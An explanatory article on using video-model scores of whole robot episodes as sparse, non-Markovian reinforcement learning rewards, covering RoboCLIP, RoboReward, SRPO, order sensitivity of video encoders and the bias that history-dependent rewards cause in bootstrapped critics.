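# Whole-trajectory video rewards as sparse, non-Markovian training signals

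## What is a whole-trajectory video reward?

A whole-trajectory video reward is a number that a video model assigns to a recording of an agent's complete attempt at a task. The model compares the recording with a sentence describing the task or a video of someone performing it, and assigns a higher number to a closer match. A learning algorithm then uses the number to train the agent. This method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by rewards.

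In most of reinforcement learning, a person writes the reward function by hand, which is harder than it sounds. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, give the example of a robot lifting an object off the ground. A useful reward would grow with the object's height, but a designer without access to the full state of the environment can't easily get that height. A camera and a one-line description of the task are easier to get.

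### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, an agent receives an *observation* from its environment, such as a camera image, and chooses an *action*, such as a small movement of a robot arm. The *state* is the full current condition of the environment, including anything the camera doesn't show. Different states can produce the same observation. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could belong to many different places, each requiring a different action. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, and training changes this rule.

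An *episode*, or *trajectory*, is one complete run from reset to termination, with all its observations and actions. Each step yields a reward, which is always a single number and may be zero. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and for 0.84 at 17, so a policy that finishes sooner has a slightly higher return. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. In episodes of fixed and known length a designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 and leave the rewards undiscounted.

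Many algorithms train a *critic* alongside the policy. The critic is a learned approximation of the *value function* $V(s)$, the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps following its current policy. The algorithm makes an action more likely in a given state if it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if the return is lower.

### A drawer that ends as it began

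Suppose a fixed camera films a robot arm in front of a closed drawer, and the arm's instruction is "open the drawer, then close it". The episode lasts 128 steps. In a successful run, the arm pulls the drawer open near step 40, pushes it shut near step 100 and returns to its resting position. The last frame then looks like the first frame, and also like the last frame of a run in which the arm never moved.

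If success and doing nothing end in the same final frame, a scorer that receives only that frame must give them the same score. A better image model would not help, because the frame doesn't show which one happened.

Many tasks don't have this problem. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid using single-frame rewards. The reward at each step was the similarity between the current frame and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater judged the agent successful in all 100 sampled runs for five of the eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. A pose can be judged from a single frame because it doesn't depend on what the humanoid did earlier.

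Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) observed in *ViSTa Dataset* that reward models of this type had until then been used only for tasks defined by a final outcome, and they collected more than 4,000 videos to test models on tasks that aren't. One problem set contrasts heating up a banana with putting it in a microwave that stays off. Another requires the model to distinguish putting a fork in a sink, turning the water on and picking the fork up again from the same three actions in a different order.

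### Rewards on states and rewards on histories

The standard theory assumes that a reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it has the form $r(s,a)$: the current state and the current action determine it, and how the agent got there is irrelevant. The humanoid's kneeling reward fits this form. A whole-episode reward has a different one,

$$R(o_0, o_1, \dots, o_T;\, g)$$

where $o_0$ to $o_T$ are the frames of the episode and $g$ is the goal. Its value depends on everything the camera recorded, and in general nobody can compute it from the last state and action alone. Such a reward is *non-Markovian*.

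The idea is much older than video models. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, defined a decision process whose reward function takes the whole history of states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ as its argument. Their example is a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for serving food only if the diner's hands were washed earlier and have stayed clean since. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, describe tasks in which an object becomes worth collecting only after the agent has met some prerequisite, and they count such rewards among those that standard methods still struggle to learn from.

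Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. Gaon and Brafman point out that the coffee robot's reward becomes Markovian again once the state includes a variable recording whether an order is outstanding. Outside pathological cases, some such addition to the state always exists. Reward machines, small automata that track which parts of a task are done, are a systematic way to supply it. For the drawer, one bit recording whether it has been open at any point in the episode would be enough.

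A designer with a sensor on the drawer could do without the bit by giving a reward of 1 at the step where the drawer goes from open to shut and ending the episode there. A drawer that starts shut can't make that transition unless something opened it first. The reward is therefore non-Markovian because the designer chose to score a recording and give the reward at the end, not because the task requires it. One bit is also enough only if the reward checks nothing but success. A video model's score depends on every frame it receives, and it may change with the speed of the arm or how long the drawer stood open. To reproduce that score exactly, the state would have to hold much more than one bit.

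The goal $g$ can be a sentence or a demonstration video. A sentence is easy to write and fits existing models, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that language tends to leave physical details open, increasingly so as tasks get longer. For example, "Open the drawer" does not specify how far. A demonstration video specifies such details and shows the intended procedure as well as the end state. But someone has to record it, and the comparison with the robot's own footage can suffer when the two differ in camera angle, object appearance or the body that performs the task.

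### When a reward arrives and what it depends on

A reward can be sparse without being non-Markovian, and vice versa, but discussions of whole-episode rewards often conflate the two properties. Sparsity concerns when the reward arrives. A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, while a *dense* reward carries information at most steps. Whether a reward is non-Markovian concerns what it depends on.

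A reward can be sparse but still Markovian. Suppose the episode begins with the drawer open and the task is only to close it. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the drawer shuts, which ends the episode, and 0 at every earlier step. The agent may take a hundred unrewarded steps first, but the state and action at the step when the drawer shuts fully determine the reward.

A reward can also be non-Markovian without being sparse. Bacchus and colleagues list a formula that rewards every state after the agent has once achieved a goal. Applied to the drawer, it would give a reward of 1 at every step from the first opening onwards, which in the successful run is 89 steps, from step 40 to step 128. This reward still depends on what happened earlier. The drawer is shut at step 20 and shut again at step 110, and the two camera images may be indistinguishable, but the reward is 0 at step 20 and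 1 at step 110.

The whole-episode score is both sparse and non-Markovian. RoboCLIP, for instance, gives zero reward at every step except the last. Each property makes *credit assignment*, working out which actions were responsible for the reward, hard, and fixing one may not fix the other. Giving a reward at every step removes the sparsity, but those rewards may still depend on the past. Even if adding memory to the state makes the reward Markovian, the agent may still wait 128 steps for it.

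### How a model compares a video with a sentence

The scorer in the simplest systems is a *video-language encoder*, which consists of two networks. One turns a clip into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length, so that both are points in one space. Training is contrastive. The procedure takes a batch of clips with their captions and adjusts the networks until each clip's vector is more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions, and the same in the opposite direction. Afterwards, clips and texts with related content lie near each other, including pairs that were never in the training data. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the clip's vector $z_v$ and the text's vector $z_d$,

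$$\cos(z_v, z_d) = \frac{z_v \cdot z_d}{\lVert z_v \rVert \, \lVert z_d \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the goal is a demonstration, the video network encodes that too, and the comparison is between two clips.

Nothing in this recipe guarantees that the vector reflects the order of events. A cheap and common way to encode a clip is to encode its frames one by one and average the results, and an average is the same in whatever order one adds the terms. The drawer shows what that costs. In the successful run the drawer stands open for about 60 of the 128 steps. In a failed run the arm might open it at step 68 and leave it open, which also makes 60 steps. The two recordings contain nearly the same frames in different arrangements, and an averaging encoder would score them nearly alike. (It would have less trouble with the run in which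 the arm never moves, because that recording contains no open drawer at all.)

Encoders that process frames jointly could in principle do better, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) explain in *ViTAL-X* that the mismatched captions in a batch usually describe other scenes with other objects, so a network can rule them out without attending to time. In existing models, they found a cosine similarity above 0.91 between a clip and the same clip reversed or with its halves swapped. In a choice between "A then B" and "B then A", three widely used encoders scored between 48% and 53%, where chance is 50% and people score about 86%. Their own model, trained on clips and captions rearranged together, reached 70%. *InstrAct* (2026) reports a similar weakness in MIL-NCE, a video-text model trained on the large instructional collection HowTo100M,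 which did much worse than competing models when the wrong captions listed the right actions in the wrong order.

*Dynamic Reflections* (2025), however, found that video and text representations match less well when the captions list events in a different order, and that the drop is largest for the video models whose representations match text best. This indicates that the better video representations do contain information about order. But a reward needs a single similarity score to rank the right order first, and this result doesn't show that it will.

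Large generative models that take in frames and answer questions in words can also score videos. Wybitul and colleagues tested three models in 2024, and the only one with more than trivial ability on sequences was a model of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On tests of pure ordering, its performance began to fall beyond four actions. Among newer models, the best open-weight ones can order two actions from sampled frames nearly as accurately as closed ones, according to the benchmark *EvOrderBench* (2026). But they also tend to answer when the frames don't contain enough evidence to determine the order, and briefly seeing one of the two actions is usually enough for them to give an answer. A scorer that does this might credit a robot with opening a drawer when the frames only show the drawer being closed.

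### Whole episode, window and prefix

A designer also has to decide which frames the model receives, and when. Three schemes are in use.

- **Whole-episode scoring** gives the model the full recording once the episode is over and yields one number.
- **Window scoring** gives the model, at each step, only the most recent $n$ frames.
- **Prefix scoring** gives the model, at each step, all frames from the start of the episode up to the current one.

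Zhang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a longer stretch of video is stronger evidence about what has happened but is less convenient to use while the episode is still running. On the final step, the prefix is the full recording, so the last prefix score equals the whole-episode score. Before that, the schemes can differ sharply. At step 105 of the successful run, a 16-frame window shows the drawer closing but not its opening about 65 steps earlier, while the prefix shows both.

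## How is a full episode scored, and do agents learn from the score?

RoboCLIP is the simplest form of whole-episode reward. Sontakke and colleagues used an existing video-language encoder, with its weights unchanged, to measure the similarity between the agent's episode and the goal, and gave the agent that similarity as its only reward. Later systems use other models and scoring scales, but several still record the episode, score it once, and train on the result.

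### From 128 frames to one number

The encoder, S3D, was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday tasks that contains no robot manipulation. Sontakke and colleagues expected that the variety of actors, backgrounds and camera angles in these clips would make the vectors depend mainly on the activity. The vector for a video of a robot arm closing a drawer should then still be close to the vector for a sentence about closing a drawer.

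Scoring an episode takes five steps:

1. A buffer stores the frames of the episode, 128 in all.
2. S3D takes clips of 32 frames, so the program thins the recording to 32 and crops each frame to its central 250 by 250 pixels.
3. The video network turns these frames into one vector $z_v$.
4. The text network turns the task description into a vector $z_d$. A demonstration video goes through steps 2 and 3 instead.
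5. The agent receives the dot product of the two vectors as its reward at the last step $T$, and zero at every step before it:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t \neq T \\ z_d \cdot z_v & t = T \end{cases}$$

This is the cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so a higher score can mean that the episode's vector points closer to the goal's direction or only that it is longer. Thinning the frames can also remove brief events. Even spacing keeps one frame in four, so the 60 steps when the drawer is open still supply about 15 frames, but a three-step slip of the gripper may not appear in any of the frames kept.

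The learning algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy and a critic on newly collected episodes and limits how much each update can change the policy. Other reinforcement learning algorithms would also work with this reward. After a fixed amount of training, Sontakke and colleagues either tested the agent without further training, to measure what they call zero-shot performance, or continued training it with the environment's true reward.

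### The first experiments

Before training any agent, the researchers checked whether S3D's scores carried any information about a simulated robot. They used Metaworld, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and collected ten videos per task with varying true rewards. They paired every task with every description and computed the correlation between the true reward and the score for each pair. Each task's own description gave the highest correlation.

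RoboCLIP then trained agents on three Metaworld tasks from text descriptions alone, such as "robot closing green drawer". The baselines were GAIL and AIRL, which train a second network to tell the agent's states from a demonstrator's and reward the agent for states that look like the demonstrator's. RoboCLIP's agents earned more than twice the zero-shot reward of the baselines on all three tasks, and completed the tasks before any training on the true reward.

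In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen whose images lie further from S3D's training data, the goal was a video of one demonstration in the same simulator. RoboCLIP's agents learned to move a kettle, slide a cabinet open and open a hinged cabinet, while the baselines mostly never touched the objects. Videos from outside the simulator also served as goals. For matching Metaworld tasks, RoboCLIP used an animated hand pushing a button, another opening a drawer and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge, and the baselines did two to three times worse. Arithmetic on a video's vector could also change the goal. Subtracting the vector for "red button" from that of a button-pushing video and adding the one for "green drawer" gave a usable reward for closing a drawer.

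RoboCLIP had an advantage of two to three times even though it computed its reward from pixels, while GAIL and AIRL received the simulator's true states. (RoboCLIP's policy also acted on the true state.) However, both baselines usually need many demonstrations, and here they had one. The result is good evidence that a pretrained video encoder extracts more from a single demonstration than these methods do, but it doesn't show how close RoboCLIP's reward comes to a well-designed one.

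The choice of tasks also limits the result. RoboCLIP scores whole episodes, but none of the tasks in its experiments requires this, because a closed drawer, a pressed button and a kettle in its place are all recognizable from a final image.

In one ablation, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP, an encoder for single images, and scored only the last frame against a text description. Zero-shot performance was very poor, which they attribute to the lack of motion information. But the swap also changed the network and its training data, so the ablation can't isolate the value of scoring the whole episode. In experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues, a simulated humanoid that received a single-frame CLIP reward at every step did learn to kneel.

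Two other ablations changed the goal and the weights. Several demonstrations worked worse than one. The dot product is linear, so adding up the scores for demonstrations $z_1, \dots, z_k$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i \cdot z_v = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i\Big) \cdot z_v$$

which is the score for a single blended goal. The blend of two good ways to open a cabinet need not be the vector of any successful episode. Sontakke and colleagues also tried an S3D network with random weights, since untrained networks sometimes give useful exploration rewards, but the best signal came from one demonstration and the pretrained network.

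### What the agents learned besides the task

The kitchen agents copied the demonstrator's movements as well as the outcome. The demonstrator had opened the sliding cabinet with a wide circular swing, and the trained agent swung the same way, missed the handle, readjusted and then made contact. For the hinged cabinet, the demonstrator had twirled the robot's wrist. The agent also twirled the wrist, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

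This shows that S3D's vector encodes how the arm moves, even in a kitchen unlike anything in its training data. It also shows a drawback of scoring the entire recording against a demonstration. The comparison can't separate the parts of the demonstration that matter from the demonstrator's habits, so the agent earns reward for copying both.

On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a faucet, agents sometimes reached the object but didn't finish the task. Sontakke and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, which raised the reward by about 200%. They also found that switching from the video score to the true reward could destabilize training. They suspect the cause is the score's scale, because S3D's dot products are small in absolute value and a value estimate fitted to them is badly off once larger rewards arrive.

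Their method for deciding when to stop training is a more serious limitation. They trained for a fixed number of steps, then picked the version of the agent that scored best on the true reward. As they acknowledge, that reward usually isn't available outside a simulator, so a person would have to watch the agent and choose. The agents in the zero-shot results therefore learned without the true reward but were selected using it.

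### RoboCLIP in other people's experiments

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three Metaworld tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. They used the same policy-learning settings for every reward and ran each five times. The text version of RoboCLIP did poorly on all three tasks, and their own method did better on each. Their method asks a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal, then fits a per-step reward to the answers. They consider RoboCLIP's poor result consistent with the original work, where it performed best with video demonstrations.

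*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the text version of RoboCLIP on eight Metaworld tasks. With two million training steps and a policy that received only camera images, RoboCLIP failed on almost all of the tasks. In the run the paper illustrates, the arm approaches a window but never closes it.

In both Sontakke's harder tasks and this window task, the agent gets near the object and stops. A likely reason is that a recording of an arm hovering at a window already contains most of what the encoder associates with "close a window". Actually closing it adds only a small change in a few frames, so the score may barely change. Neither group tested this explanation.

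*Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its agents carried out instructions with two consecutive parts in simulated homes, and each received one reward at the end of the episode. Agents trained on RoboCLIP's whole-video similarity score reached an average completion rate of 29.3% across four kinds of room, compared with 3.0% for those trained on CLIP's similarity score for the last frame and 75.3% for those trained on the simulator's own success signal. All agents trained under otherwise equal conditions, with human demonstrations in their data from the start, and the figures are the highest rates reached during training.

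### Replacing the similarity with a grade

Kim and colleagues' own scorer, ALVA, narrows that gap. It prompts a large generative model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments, to describe in words what changed from frame to frame, ten frames at a time. A second query, containing only the resulting summary and the instruction, returns a grade from 0 (no relevant progress) to 3 (complete). The agent receives this grade at the last step and zero before that. Agents trained this way reached 57.8%. The scorer gave full marks to fewer than 1% of failed episodes, but it also failed to give them to about a third of successful ones. The description stage takes around 25 seconds, which is acceptable once per episode but far too slow at every step.

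In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade robots' attempts at tasks. It takes the full video of an attempt and the task description, and outputs a whole number from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose a five-point scale after comparing different kinds of learned end-of-episode reward on three simulated tasks. Agents trained on graded progress did nearly as well as agents trained on the true success signal, while those trained on a learned reward of 0 or 1 did much worse. So agents can learn much more from a single end-of-episode score if it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

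Most public robot recordings show successes, which makes it hard to train a model to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues created failures in two ways. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short and lowered the grade, to train the model not to give full marks to an arm that has only approached its object. On a test set of 2,831 episodes, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 0.85 points. The error rose to 1.08 without the shortened videos and to 1.45 without either kind of created failure.

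The larger model, with eight billion parameters, had an error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models they tested. They then used it to train a real robot arm, starting with a policy that already succeeded in 5% to 10% of attempts. For comparison, they repeated the training with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, and with a person awarding 1 for success and 0 for failure. In every case the reward came once, at the end of the episode. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials each.

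| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

On the drawer task, RoboReward and the person differ by two successes, which could easily be chance with so few trials. The improvement over the starting policy is much too large to be chance. This is the clearest demonstration among these studies that a physical robot can learn from a single video score per episode. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of agents trained with it.

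But RoboReward's grade is a whole-episode score only in a limited sense. The model receives the history, but its training labels mostly concern how the episode ended. The prompt, which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces in full, includes the instruction to "judge only the final state". The lowest grade, 1, applies when that state shows no change relevant to the command. A successful run of "open the drawer, then close it" ends with the drawer shut, just as it began, so a literal reading of the rubric would give it a 1.

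The benchmark has the same limit. *Robometer* (2026) attributes the strong results of large general models on it partly to its five coarse labels and partly to its focus on the final frame alone. High scores on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a process.

The end state can also be hard to judge. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes an episode in which a robot was told to put an onion into a big pot, but put an egg there instead and left the onion on the table. The correct grade is 1, but the two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5. An agent in training would have received nearly full reward for moving the wrong object and become more likely to do it again.

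The models are more dependable for comparing finished attempts. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots and concluded that the best final scores rank whole episodes well enough for selecting and filtering them. RoboReward, which learned to grade how episodes end, was good at filtering finished episodes but worst at detecting moments when a robot undid its earlier progress.

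### Scoring failures by their distance from successes

In *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the environment reports whether each episode succeeded. A success gets a reward of 1, and the video model only ranks the failures. Computing the score requires neither a sentence nor a demonstration.

To do this, V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on large amounts of video, turns each complete recording into a vector $h_i$. An algorithm groups the vectors of the successful episodes into clusters, and the distance $d_i$ of a failed episode is the squared distance from $h_i$ to the nearest cluster centre. The reward is then

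$$g_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if episode } i \text{ succeeded} \\ \phi\!\left(\dfrac{d_i - \bar d}{\sigma_d}\right) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances of all failed episodes. The function $\phi$ produces values between 0 and 1, with larger ones for smaller distances.

There is no critic. Following an earlier method called GRPO, Fei and colleagues compare each episode with the others in its group:

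$$\hat A_i = \frac{g_i - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every action in episode $i$ becomes more likely if $\hat A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Scoring failures by distance lets the agent learn from near misses as well as successes. In an invented group of five episodes with one success, giving every failure 0 produces an advantage of 2 for the success and −0.5 for each failure, whether the robot dropped the object just short of the basket or never moved. If the failures instead score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the best of them has an advantage of about +0.8 and the worst about −1.35. But every action in an episode gets the same advantage, so the action that dropped the object gets as much encouragement as the actions that carried it toward the basket.

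Fei and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. They began with a robot policy that had been trained on one demonstration per task and succeeded 48.9% of the time. After about 200 training steps, it succeeded 99.2% of the time. On the suite of longest tasks, its success rate rose from 17.3% to 98.6%.

Most of that final success rate doesn't depend on the video score. Two systems in the paper's comparison, SimpleVLA-RL and RLinf, learn from the success signal alone and reach 96.9% and 98.0%, though RLinf also takes input from a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own position. The score mainly speeds up learning. SRPO improved faster than GRPO trained on success and failure alone, especially on long tasks. The choice of video model also matters. Training stalled at around 85% when ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, replaced V-JEPA 2.

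SRPO also needs some successes to start with, because it scores failures by comparing them with successes. The other strong results also relied on existing successes. RoboReward improved a policy that already succeeded occasionally, and Kim and colleagues supplied human demonstrations. RoboCLIP's agents had to discover the behaviour using only the video score, and their results were the least reliable.

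### Does the score depend on the order of events?

None of these training experiments tests whether an agent gets a lower reward for doing the right things in the wrong order. The evidence on this question comes from tests of the video models themselves, and it has changed considerably since 2024.

ViSTa, a dataset by Wybitul and colleagues, separates recognizing objects and actions from tracking their order. In its general problems, a model must match videos of several actions to descriptions that differ in objects and actions as well as order. In its permutation problems, only the order differs. The researchers scored each video with CLIP by averaging the vectors of 32 frames, which discards the frames' order. CLIP still did well on many general problems, and its performance held steady for sequences of up to eight actions. On permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP, a video encoder that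 takes eight frames, barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o's score on these problems fell by about half as sequences grew to eight actions. A scorer can therefore appear to follow a long task when it is only recognizing the objects.

Another way to test for order is to shuffle the frames. *Moment-Video* (2026) did this on 1,000 questions about brief events with versions of three recent open models, Qwen, Intern and Gemma. Accuracy fell by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points. The models had answered only between 18% and 27% correctly to begin with, so they lost from about an eighth to over a quarter of their correct answers. On a subset of the questions, deleting the frames that showed the decisive event lowered accuracy considerably more. However, *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that shuffling measures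 whether the presented order helps accuracy, which is only one part of understanding time. Many questions have the same answer in any order.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the test directly to several video rewards by cutting expert robot videos into chunks and shuffling them. Its own reward, DiTaR, fell by 16.8% on one dataset. Diffusion Reward, which is based on how uncertain a video diffusion model is about the next frame, hardly changed. VIPER, which rewards frames that a video prediction model considers likely, fell when the chunks were out of order but rose when frames were repeated, so an agent might earn more reward by standing still. The sample was small, at 16 episodes per dataset, and none of these rewards is a single similarity score like RoboCLIP's. Still, the results show that a video reward isn't necessarily sensitive to the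 order of frames.

The best current models do much better. *EvOrderBench* tests whether a model can tell which of two actions came first from four or six frames of a real recording. When the frames showed the order, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.7% of the time, and the best open model, Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning, 95.0%. When they didn't, the correct response was to say so, and the models scored 96.9% and 83.3%. Without step-by-step reasoning, the open model's scores fell to 77.0% when the frames showed the order and 69.5% when they didn't. For sequences of two actions, recognizing order is therefore no longer the obstacle it was for the encoders, provided that the designer has the resources to run a model that reasons about each episode.

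The reasoning versions of the open models still make a mistake that matters for rewards. When a clip began after the first action, so that its result was already visible in the opening frame, they often took that result as proof that the action had come first. They correctly declined to answer in only 11% to 57% of these cases. A drawer that was already open at reset could mislead a scorer that makes the same mistake.

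*Robo2Process* (2026) finds that, across 11 open models, those that did better on questions about the course of a manipulation also made smaller errors when grading episodes on RoboReward's benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But that benchmark grades end states, so the correlation may only mean that stronger models are better at both tasks.

A designer can also give the scorer the order of events instead of relying on it to infer the order from the frames. Kim and colleagues tried this by adding the agent's list of executed commands to the video. With video alone, their scorer correctly judged the success or failure of 45.3% of episodes. Adding time labels to the frames raised this to 48.3%, adding the command list instead raised it to 64.8%, and adding both raised it to 71.5%.

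## What goes wrong when the reward depends on history?

Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes. It gives 1 to a recording in which the drawer opens and then closes, and 0 to one in which the arm never touches the drawer. An agent can still have trouble learning from these scores, because most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current state contains everything that matters for future reward.

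### One state, two histories

Two episodes are in the same state at step 110, with the drawer shut and the arm at rest. In one, the arm opened the drawer at step 40 and shut it at step 100, so the final score will be 1. In the other, the arm hasn't touched the drawer and won't touch it before the end, so the final score will be 0.

Assume that the two kinds of episode are equally common in the training data, and ignore discounting. A critic that receives only the current state must make one prediction $v$ for both. Its average squared error is

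$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - v)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - v)^2$$

which is smallest at $v = 0.5$. This prediction is right on average and wrong by 0.5 in every episode. More data or a larger network won't help, because the two inputs are identical.

If successes made up 90% of the data, the best prediction would be 0.9. The value of a shut drawer at step 110 therefore depends on what the agent tends to do before that step. It changes during training even if the agent's behaviour from that step onwards stays the same. The amount of harm depends on how the algorithm uses the prediction.

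### Algorithms that use the final score directly

The simplest policy gradient methods run a whole episode, wait for the score and then adjust the policy. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of an entire episode $\tau$ is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

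Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on $\theta$. The gradient of the expected score is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

In the derivation, the score $R(\tau)$ is only a number that multiplies the sum. It doesn't have to depend on the last state alone, so a video model's score of the whole recording is as valid here as any other reward.

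Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version in which both the rewards and the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent may also have a memory, and the gradient covers both how it updates that memory and how it chooses actions. A single episode gives an unbiased estimate of this gradient. They also proved that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, although that point may not be the best policy available. The leading term in their bound grows with the episode length to the power 3.5, so doubling the length multiplies that term by about 11.

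A state-only critic's errors add noise but don't change the expected gradient if the algorithm only subtracts the critic's prediction from the final score. In the drawer example, the actions at step 110 then get +0.5 in the successful episode and −0.5 in the other. A policy without memory chooses actions with the same probabilities in both, so the two adjustments cancel on average. SRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic and instead compares whole episodes with one another.

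An older paper, Pendrith and McGarity's *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*, makes a similar distinction for learners whose policies depend only on the current observation. If such a learner uses actual, undiscounted returns, the best of these policies are equilibrium points, so a learner that reaches one has no incentive to leave. This guarantee fails if the learner discounts rewards or bases its updates on later predictions. A single score at the end of a fixed-length episode needs no discount, so a designer can easily use actual, undiscounted returns.

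### Critics that learn from their own predictions

Waiting for the final score is slow, and many algorithms bootstrap instead. They rely on the Bellman equation,

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

which equates the value of a state with the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A bootstrapped critic uses the right-hand side as its training target, with its own prediction in place of $V(s_{t+1})$. This works only if the next state contains everything that affects later rewards. Bacchus and colleagues called this the key difficulty with non-Markovian rewards, since most standard optimization methods rest on Bellman's principle and therefore don't apply.

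At step 20, the agent can pull the drawer open or leave it alone. If an agent that opens the drawer also shuts it, both choices lead to the same state at step 110, where the critic predicts 0.5. Every reward on the way is zero, so bootstrapping carries the 0.5 back to both choices. The learned values therefore don't favor opening the drawer, even though opening it leads to a score of 1 and leaving it alone leads to a score of 0. An algorithm using full returns would have credited the choices with those scores.

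Partial credit can make things worse. Suppose the scorer gives 0.6 to an episode in which the drawer opens and stays open. At step 99 the drawer is open. Pushing it shut leads to a state with a predicted value of 0.5, while leaving it open leads to 0.6, so the agent learns to leave it open, even though pushing it shut would earn 1. Once the agent stops shutting drawers, the only shut drawers in new data at step 110 are ones it never touched. The predicted value of that state then falls to 0, which gives the agent even less reason to shut the drawer.

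Han, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, proved that this kind of error can drive an agent away from the best policy even if it starts with that policy. In their theory, the agent receives one reward at the end of each time interval, and that reward may depend on everything the agent did during the interval. A whole-episode score is the case where a single interval covers the whole episode.

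In their example, each episode has two steps and starts in state A or B with equal probability. From B, the only action leads to D and adds −1 to the total reward. From A, the agent can go to D, which adds 1, or to C, which adds 0.01. The second step adds nothing, but the agent receives the total only at that step. The best policy goes from A to D and earns 0 on average. Under that policy, episodes that reach D end with totals of 1 and −1 equally often, so a critic predicts 0 at D, while it predicts 0.01 at C. The agent therefore switches to C, and its average reward drops to −0.495 (without discounting).

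Han and colleagues call this *fixed-point bias*. It arises even with exact tables in place of neural networks and fresh data from the current policy. The best policy in the example needs no memory, since the agent only has to go from A to D, but the critic's estimates must depend on where the episode began.

### What Q-learning converges to

Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state by bootstrapping from the best action in the next state. One might expect a history-dependent reward to make these estimates fluctuate forever, but Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, proved that they settle under fairly broad conditions. Long-run averages of the data must exist, and every pair of state and action must keep recurring. The limit satisfies

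$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, but $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ are averages over the histories that led to state $s$ while the learner was collecting data. For the shut drawer, the average final reward is 0.5, as before. Q-learning converges to the correct solution of this averaged problem, but the problem itself depends on how the learner collects data.

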